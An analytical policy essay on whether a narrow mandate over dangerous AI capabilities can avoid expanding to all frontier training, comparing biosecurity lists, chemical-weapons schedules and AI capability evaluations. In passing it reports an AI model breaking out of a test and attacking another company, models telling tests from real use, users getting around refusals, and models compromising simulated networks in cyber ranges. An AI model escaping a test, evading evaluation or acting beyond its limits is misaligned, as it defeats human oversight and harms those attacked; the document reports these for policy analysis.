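# Can a mandate over dangerous AI capabilities stay narrow?

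## The question and the argument for collapse

A narrow mandate over dangerous AI capabilities is legal authority over a short list of things AI systems can do, and over nothing else in AI. The custodian, the body that holds the mandate, could be a government agency, a licensed company or an international organisation. The custodian alone would possess the listed capabilities or decide who may have them. Everyone else could still build, sell and study the rest of AI.

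The idea rests on an analogy with the state's control of weapons. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht recounts how early nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, then kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each new military technology. American law has a closer precedent in the Federal Select Agent Program. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, undergo a security assessment and submit to inspection. The programme can leave the rest of biology alone because a listed pathogen is a distinct physical thing kept in a particular place.

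Four capabilities are the main candidates for an AI list:

- Biological design: a model guides someone with no scientific training through the making of a new pathogen.
- Offensive hacking: a model finds an unknown flaw in a power plant's software and writes the program that exploits it.
- Automated AI research: a model runs the experiments that produce a more capable successor.
- Mass persuasion: a model writes political falsehoods to suit each individual reader and spreads them with little human help.

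These capabilities come in the same models as ordinary, useful ones. The model that can break into the power plant can also fix bugs for an online shop. In April 2026 Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, discussed Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had judged too good at hacking for general release. He said that such systems are both weapons and ordinary commercial software. If so, a custodian may be unable to do its narrow job without controlling all frontier training, meaning the training of every general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Here, "collapse" means that outcome.

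### How developers train and release a model

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and code. Over several months, using thousands of specialised chips, it adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, to sharpen a skill or make it refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers, though larger initial runs still help. A capability can therefore appear some time after the training run that a custodian examined.

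A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, often with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. Or it can publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter, and that the developer cannot recall. The developer's own staff usually use the model internally before either kind of release.

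### The argument and its premises

The argument for collapse has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The dangerous capability comes from general training, and not from a separate effort to build it.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce it.
3. Developers cannot remove it cheaply once a model has it.
4. Guarding the use of the model is not enough.
5. Therefore the custodian must control every frontier training run.

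The first premise has good support. As Anderljung and colleagues point out, next-token prediction on broad data produces models that translate, summarise, reason in several steps and complete code. But some dangerous systems are narrow from the start. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, partly because the law can deal more easily with someone who builds one on purpose. For capabilities that arise in general models, the premise depends on whether each is separable, meaning that a developer can withhold, remove or guard it without much harm to the model's other abilities. The answer may well be different for hacking and AI research than for biological design and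 persuasion, so a drafter has to test each capability separately.

The second premise is more contested. A model's overall performance tends to rise smoothly with computing power, size and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute this. Ball considers Mythos "right about on trend" for its size and training compute, and says that people had forecast expert-level hacking for years. Even if he is right, such a trend only identifies the largest training runs as a class, so a custodian could use it to ignore small models but not to tell which of next year's frontier models is harmless. This matters when a drafter decides which models the mandate covers, usually by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

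Two arguments support the third premise, but neither measures what is lost when a capability is removed. The first is that attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. For example, the skill of finding software flaws also helps defenders patch them. The second, from Leicht, is that anyone with an open-weight model can undo limits on a specific capability through further training. The proper test of the premise is the experimental results of data filtering (leaving chosen material out of the training data), unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge), and designs that confine a capability to a separate module or system.

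On the fourth premise, safeguards fail in several ways. Users find phrasings that get around a model's refusals, thieves can copy the parameters, and developers sometimes publish them. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. Still, a recipe for a pathogen harms nobody until someone obtains the materials, which is why Anderljung and colleagues want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Hacking has no such physical step, since an attack can go straight from the model to its target. Tests of this premise therefore concern both the safeguards that developers apply at release and the physical steps between a model's answer and the harm.

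A mandate collapses if all four premises hold for even one capability on its list. They must all hold for the same capability, so a drafter can sometimes restore a narrow mandate by removing a single item. The conclusion can be tested separately by asking whether a custodian can check compliance without inspecting every run, and whether the law can keep the agency within its limits.

### Four degrees of control

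The conclusion depends heavily on what "control" means. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can hide as much as it explains, and "control" has the same fault. Control has at least four degrees. Under notice, developers must tell the custodian about a model. Under inspection, the custodian may also test it. Under licence, the custodian may also permit or refuse it. Under custody, the custodian holds and runs the model.

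Suppose that all four premises are true of hacking. Any frontier training run might then produce a dangerous hacker, so the custodian needs notice of every one. Only tests will show which finished models have the skill, so it also has to test them all. So the argument may well succeed for notice and inspection.

Even a custodian that tests every model needs the power to refuse a licence only to those that have the dangerous capability and lack adequate safeguards. It has no reason to refuse a model that passes. The argument for withholding permission from every training run by default needs a further premise, that the tests are too unreliable for a pass to mean much. The argument for custody needs a stronger premise, that either the danger arrives before any test can catch it or no outside developer can keep the model secure.

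The evidence on testing somewhat supports the case for licensing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before deployment has become harder, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. But doubt about a test does not automatically lead to a refusal. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

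Current proposals sit at different points on this scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. This framework requires inspection but not a licence, and its force depends on how many staff the centre has. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of tying tests to release dates. She argued that tests at release will be rushed and that unreleased models can leak or be misused inside the company.

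Anthropic's own proposals moved up the scale within six months. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework lists only four risks: biological weapons, attacks by hackers on critical infrastructure, AI systems that escape human control, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. But Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would apply according to training compute and the developer's revenue or research spending. Their coverage is therefore already general, even though the list of risks is short.

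In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but called for laws that would also govern the pace of development. The government could block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a capable new model to improve future ones. Whether such a power stays narrow depends on how legislators define "capabilities". If they measure progress on the listed dangers, many training runs could proceed without restriction, but if they measure general ability, the power would apply to the whole frontier.

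Meanwhile, the American government has begun something like licensing without any such law. After the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, an *Economist* editorial carried by Mint concluded that America "has started licensing AI releases". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute or threshold limits this power and that nobody knows which agency is responsible. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to go much further and take over the companies.

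### Who accepts the argument

Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the reasoning behind premises two to four. They argue that frontier models need their own regulation because dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly, safeguards on deployed models fail, and models spread quickly. Rules for particular sectors, such as medicine or policing, would miss criminals and hostile states. Their definition covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. This is a sensible precaution, but it brings in nearly every new frontier model. The scheme avoids collapse because its powers are graduated, starting with standards and reporting and rising through audits and penalties to licences. They reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, but think that even there a licence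 to deploy may not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) openly propose full custody in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but one definition is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would make cloud-computing companies stop any other training run above a set size, and they suggest 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) as the limit. They also sketch a version with two thresholds, in which runs above the lower one would face oversight and audits and runs above the higher one would be prohibited by default. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would stay unrestricted.

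They go this far because advanced systems might improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model would come too late. Custody needs the same premise, but the paper gives little evidence for it. The paper also leaves political feasibility aside. It acknowledges another weakness, that better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with less computation. It proposes lowering the threshold over time, so the prohibited zone would grow even if the list of dangers did not. The suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is already a tenth of the 10²⁵ at which Anthropic's 2026 framework would begin to apply.

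Later work on treaties faces the same difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to keep its research restrictions as narrow as possible, but they target more capable general models, meaning the frontier itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a single global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to a member state.

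Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, starts from much the same premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that people will do no harm with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can with a computer or a pen. The only sure way to prevent misuse, he argues, is to deny people direct access. But this would give those who keep full access an enormous advantage over everyone else, and would make a board that licenses development "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate risky applications and better protect sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories.

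Howard claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does harm only in use. This claim has been harder to defend since 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Leicht cites. If the test counts as a "use", then use begins inside the laboratory, before there is any application to regulate. Howard's point about concentrated power does not depend on this claim, and it applies more to custody than to notice or inspection.

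Ball's objections are more practical. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and he doubts that a government project could employ them, or that taxpayers would pay for the data centres. He also rejects a single licensing body, because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency and because both industry and its opponents would pressure it. A narrow mandate partly answers the worry about varied risks, since it gives the agency only a few to handle, but it does nothing about the pressure. Ball prefers disclosure rules, government testing for national-security risks, and private auditors who verify what companies claim about their safeguards, which amounts to notice and inspection. He has since announced on The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he is joining OpenAI, so he now has a stake in the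 outcome.

Leicht expects the state to take control whatever the merits, and his account of how this will happen doesn't require strict proof of the premises. An official asks whether users can train the guardrails out of an open-weight model, and the answer is yes. The official then asks whether rivals could copy a closed model by training on its answers, whether a paying customer might get around its refusals, and whether someone might steal it from the data centre. Companies can reply only that each of these is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy officials with little tolerance for risk. The state extends its reach a little further with each question. Since Leicht sees no way to stop this, he wants to divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Dividing power this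 way would make abuse harder, but several agencies could still jointly control all frontier training.

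## Writing the list of covered capabilities

A drafter can describe what a mandate covers in three ways, and most real lists mix them. The list can name specific things, such as the plague bacterium or the nerve agent sarin. It can describe things by their function, such as any virus altered to escape a vaccine. Or it can end in a catch-all, such as "any other capability that could cause mass casualties", and leave the custodian to work out what that includes.

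A list of names is the easiest to obey, because a laboratory manager can check the freezer for listed organisms. But it leaves out anything nobody had made or thought of when the drafters wrote it, and it can include harmless strains along with deadly ones. A list of functions can cover new threats, but somebody has to predict what an experiment will produce, and medicine often needs the same functions. A catch-all leaves out almost nothing, but nobody can be sure in advance whether it applies to them, and the custodian can expand its own job without going back to the legislature.

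The nearest AI equivalent to naming an organism on a biosecurity list is naming a task an examiner can test for, such as "writes a working attack on an unpatched flaw in power-plant software". That entry would miss a model that writes the same kind of attack on hospital software. Broadening the wording to "attacks critical software" would cover that model, but the entry would then describe a function instead of naming a task. American biosecurity officials recently made the same shift to describing functions, after decades of listing organisms by name.

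### The select-agent list

Congress called for the American list of dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, in response to a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white-supremacist ties, bought the bacteria from a commercial culture collection in 1995. No law forbade him to own them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that a section of the 1996 anti-terrorism act required the health department to list agents that could threaten the public and to write rules for transferring them.

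Those rules dealt with transfers and training. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act addressed possession for the first time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, it barred "restricted persons", including Americans with criminal records and nonresident aliens from designated countries, from select-agent research. A second law, in 2002, required everyone holding a listed agent to notify the government. Besides the registration, background checks and inspections described earlier, holders of a listed agent must now keep an inventory, follow transfer procedures and physically secure the building. Within six years, the regime for listed agents had grown from supervising transfers to something close to licensing.

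The health secretary must review the list at least every two years, weighing how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The agriculture department does the same for threats to animals and plants. Changes normally go through public rule-making, which is slow but can remove agents as well as add them. In 2012 the health department added the SARS coronavirus, nine years after the outbreak, and removed the fungus that causes valley fever.

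Synthetic and modified organisms are harder to cover with a list of names. The 1918 influenza virus was extinct until scientists rebuilt it from preserved tissue. They published the work in October 2005, and the government listed the reconstructed virus that same month. The rules now cover genetic material that could produce a listed virus, as well as modified forms of listed agents, while officials exempt weakened strains one by one. The rules do not cover unlisted relatives of these agents. In 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not a select agent, from mail-order DNA.

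Drafters have also tried defining an agent by genetic resemblance. A 2004 statute on smallpox covers any derivative with more than 85 percent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. Other poxviruses are naturally that similar, including the one in the smallpox vaccine, so in 2008 the Justice Department had to issue an opinion that the law did not cover them. The federal standard for screening mail-order DNA was also due to switch from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had not appeared.

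Even a short list can make research on the listed items more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. The field grew, with more papers, more authors and more organisations working together, but each paper cost far more. According to *Pathogen Security*, a later review, $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and 3 afterwards. The number fell from 14 to 6 for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium that served as the control. The cost of a paper therefore rose nearly sixfold for anthrax and more than doubled for Ebola, while it rose by about half for the control. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*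 adds that the laws restricted collaboration with foreign scientists.

The rules cannot account for the whole drop in papers per dollar. *Pathogen Security* objects that the study ignored what kind of research people were doing, and a sudden increase in funding can itself lower the ratio, because new laboratories spend before they publish. Still, the direct burden fell on people who worked with listed agents. Researchers working on *Klebsiella*, which was not listed, did not have to register, and sparing people like them is the main benefit of listing agents by name.

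### From fifteen agents to any agent

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate science whose results someone could turn to serious harm. The US government wrote its first policy on it in March 2012, soon after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets. The policy combined names with functions. Federally funded work needed extra oversight only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins *and* researchers could expect one of seven effects:

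- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent.

Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces most of these categories to the Fink Report of 2004. The policy stayed small because it covered only research that both involved a listed agent and produced one of the listed effects. It therefore excluded reading the genome of plague, which produced none of the effects, and making a cold virus more contagious, which involved no listed agent.

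The list contained no coronaviruses. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the next revision, in 2024, to the COVID-19 pandemic and to worries about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the pandemic virus. The new policy extended the list to every select agent and to other pathogens in the higher biosafety risk groups, and put pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in a separate category. Even scientists who feared for useful virus research were largely optimistic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" and hoped for thoughtful implementation.

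That version took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

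The policy kept the seven effects almost word for word but replaced the named agents with a general definition. A "biological agent" is now any biologically derived toxin, or any microorganism or component of one that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Bread mould fits this definition, but ordinary baking is not covered because the policy applies only to research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Its examples of these consequences range from overwhelmed hospitals to trade losses in a farm commodity.

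The policy then distinguishes two degrees of likelihood. Federal agencies cannot fund a project that aims at one of the seven effects, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the consequences could be that serious. If the project "could potentially" produce one of the effects, it goes to a single independent board, which must be satisfied that the work will stay within what is permitted. "Potential" here means that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns institutions that they will need defensible procedures for telling the two degrees apart, since no list of pathogens will settle which one applies.

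Officials have widened the scope from 15 agents to almost any agent, and have replaced extra review with a ban on funding. An institution that takes federal life-science money must now check all its life-science research against the definitions, and must report privately funded work that might qualify. Thousands of laboratories therefore have to show that the prohibition does not cover their work, even if it turns out to affect few projects. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

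The argument for collapse led to the same split for AI, where a custodian with narrow powers of refusal may still need to be notified of every model. Someone drafting an AI mandate can watch for the same changes of wording: deleting the named items but keeping the functions, adding "potential" before a defined term, or requiring everyone to prove that they are outside the scope.

Early effects suggest how broadly a functional definition can apply. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and officials also stopped some antibody studies. In Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out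 anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall, who was hopeful in 2024, now thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious-disease research generally. Much depends on the guidance that funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue.

One explanation for the widening comes from Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy and argues that no number of lists can cover everything the life sciences might produce. This explains the 2024 revision well, since the old list had left out the family of viruses that people were most worried about. It explains the 2026 change less well, because officials could have kept adding names, and an incomplete list is no reason to turn review into prohibition. The administration had also concluded that some research should not happen at all, and the pandemic had made that position popular.

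The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, is widening a different set of rules, less out of alarm. Its guidelines have applied for nearly fifty years to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August would extend them to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk work. A table of the changes from NIH (2026) shows that they would newly cover ordinary disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions. The old guidelines were limited to a technique, although the danger had never depended on it. An AI mandate written around today's training methods could become outdated in the same way.

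Some limits have held. The 2026 policy works through federal funding, so it doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take none, although a working group will explore how to reach such research. The select-agent rules also continue unchanged, so the government still decides who may keep an organism by its name, even though it now uses functions to decide which experiments to fund.

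### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deliberately keeps its definition of a chemical weapon separate from its lists of chemicals. The definition covers any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Three schedules of named chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little peaceful use, such as sarin, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

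Two attacks in 2018 tested both parts. Chlorine is on no schedule because waterworks and factories use it everywhere, but investigators for the convention's organisation concluded that the Syrian air force broke the ban by dropping it on the town of Douma. In Salisbury, England, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. The schedules did not include Novichoks then, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

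For a narrow mandate, combining a broad test with a list works better than using either alone. The broad test applies to what people do with a chemical, so a chlorine attack can be a crime without an inspectorate supervising every swimming pool. Routine checks apply to the chemicals named on the list, although states must also declare large plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors may visit some of them.

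Only part of the pattern carries over to AI. A law could forbid anyone to use any model to build a pathogen or attack a power grid, and require testing and licences only for models with listed capabilities. But the general-purpose criterion depends heavily on quantity. For example, a tonne of chlorine is normal at a waterworks but not in an apartment. Quantity doesn't help to distinguish legitimate from criminal possession of a model that can write attack software, because a security team and a criminal can use the same file, and copies are almost free.

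### What the AI lists contain

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model above a compute threshold. The chapter lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI's list is in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities it tests for and when it must add safeguards. The comparison below also includes Anthropic's proposal for a federal law.

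| | EU Code, July 2025 | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No separate entry | Within "model autonomy" | Yes | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Within "model autonomy" | Under study only | Yes |

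Every list includes biology and hacking, but the lists differ on other capabilities, such as persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted five criteria for the capabilities it tracks. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what people could do without the AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly. A stream of false stories that changes a few votes in each town does its damage gradually, and it is hard to measure how much of that damage a model caused. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list and left it to other measures, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, however, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

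OpenAI's criteria are useful even to a drafter who disagrees with the result, because they give a reason to leave out a danger that is real but a poor subject for this kind of mandate. The procedure is less reassuring, since OpenAI only had to publish a new version of its document, whereas taking the valley fever fungus off the select-agent list required a federal rule-making with public comment. A company's list is therefore weak evidence of what a law should contain, even when the reasoning behind it is good.

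The EU Code also has a catch-all. Besides assessing the four named risks, developers must look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is hard to think of a serious harm outside those headings. Unlike the chemical convention, which divides its duties, the Code requires developers to analyse and mitigate any further systemic risk they identify much as they would a named one. In practice, the small number of models covered limits the Code more than the list of four risks does.

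A list of functions can also cover models outside the frontier. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops on regulation, give the example of an advanced version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a model could pose serious risks, though it is nothing like the large general models people usually have in mind. They also describe two ways to handle uncertain cases. A regulator can start with a tight definition and add models to it, or start with a broad one and let companies earn exemptions by behaving responsibly, as American copyright law does for websites that remove infringing material on request. The tight definition is safer for a mandate meant to stay narrow, because each addition has to be argued for in public. Under a broad definition, the burden falls on whoever wants an exemption, as it now does on American biologists.

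### A pathogen and a model that can help design one

Gene therapists often use a harmless virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Many patients already have antibodies against that virus, so researchers redesign its outer shell to get past them. An AI model that is good at proposing such redesigns could make treatment possible for people whom doctors currently have to turn away. But getting past immunity is one of the seven effects in the American policy, and a similar skill applied to a dangerous virus could help defeat a vaccine. Should a list entry that reads "can help design a pathogen" cover this model?

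An inspector can identify plague by sequencing a sample, but a model provides no such sample, so whoever writes the list must define each word of the entry. "Help" depends on who receives it, since a virologist may need only a hint, while a novice would also need to be taught laboratory work. It also depends on what else is available. If a search engine or last year's model gives the same advice, the new model adds little, and that comparison changes every year. "Can" depends on how the model is tested, because a model that fails when an examiner asks it directly may succeed after fine-tuning or with a specialised biology program attached. "Design" may mean producing a finished genome or making one useful suggestion among fifty bad ones.

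The 2026 research policy mostly avoids this problem. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments in computational work. Even a government willing to drop its list of pathogens therefore applied its prohibition mainly to laboratory work, where there is again a physical object to identify.

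OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how a drafter might do better. A model reaches its "high" level in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices with a basic technical background enough meaningful help to create a *known* biological or chemical threat. That wording settles three of the questions: whom the model helps, towards what, and against which baseline. Fixing the baseline in 2021 matters most, since otherwise each new model could stay below the threshold by being only slightly more dangerous than the last. The gene-therapy model would probably fall outside the entry, because a novice with a redesigned viral shell is still a long way from a weapon.

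It is still unclear what counts as "meaningful", and only a test can settle it. When Toner and Fist wrote, there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and they thought it premature to put any into law. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it helps, whereas any competent laboratory will identify a plague sample correctly. When teams disagree, the scope of the mandate depends on whose test the custodian adopts.

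## Testing whether hacking and AI research can be separated

Before putting hacking or automated AI research on a list, a drafter can test whether the capability is separable with three questions:

1. Across many models, does the capability rise in step with general capability?
2. Does it appear in models that nobody trained for it?
3. Does a model denied it lose other skills that people value?

If all three answers are yes, the capability is part of what makes a general model good, and a custodian has to cover every frontier model to control it. If all three are no, the capability is closer to a separate product that a law can single out. Mixed answers can help a drafter too. For example, a capability might rise with general ability only because the richest developers also train for it hardest. The custodian could then regulate only that training.

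### A worked correlation

Suppose five models take a broad exam, a hacking test, and a test of how well they resist prompts meant to trick them into breaking their rules. Rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Broad exam | Hacking | Resisting tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For five models, this is 1 − 6S/120. A result of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and a result near 0 means that the two orders have little relation.

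Between the exam and the hacking test, only C and D swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Between the exam and the test of resisting tricks, S is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. The exam results alone therefore predict fairly well which of these models hack best, but not which are hardest to trick.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Safetywashing* to catch developers presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety, and applied it to 26 chat models. To get a single number for each model's general ability, they took its scores on twelve standard tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores. They then correlated this number with results on many safety tests, including an exam on knowledge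 useful for cyberattacks.

Ren and colleagues scored that exam so that wrong answers counted as safer, which made its correlation with general ability −0.86. Hacking knowledge itself therefore had a correlation of 0.86 with general ability, and almost exactly the same correlation with training compute. The general tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. Resistance to trick prompts had a correlation with general ability of between about −0.28 and −0.43, so the method doesn't find that everything rises with ability.

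The result has two limits for someone drafting a mandate. Answering exam questions about attacks doesn't show that a model can carry one out. The correlation also describes only the models built so far, when few developers were trying to make one that was excellent at everything except hacking.

### How closely hacking follows general ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has models carry out attacks on practice systems. For one series of tasks, it estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's 2025 models, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then shortened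 the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

AISI compares its estimate with results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the software engineering tasks AI systems can complete. METR's results imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months. Although the two groups used different tasks, their rates are similar, as one would expect if hacking is mostly an application of programming skill. But the hacking estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

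AISI also builds "ranges", simulated company networks for a model to break into. One of them, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small, badly defended companies.

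The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public can do with them. The range also had no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

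Even so, much of what the models did to succeed would be hard to label as hacking in another setting. Given an objective but no instructions for reaching it, they formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and repaired or wrote their own tools.

All these models are general-purpose, and so are the open-weight models that trail them. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Hacking ability rises with general ability in models from several developers and on several kinds of measurement, so it clearly passes the first part of the test for being inseparable.

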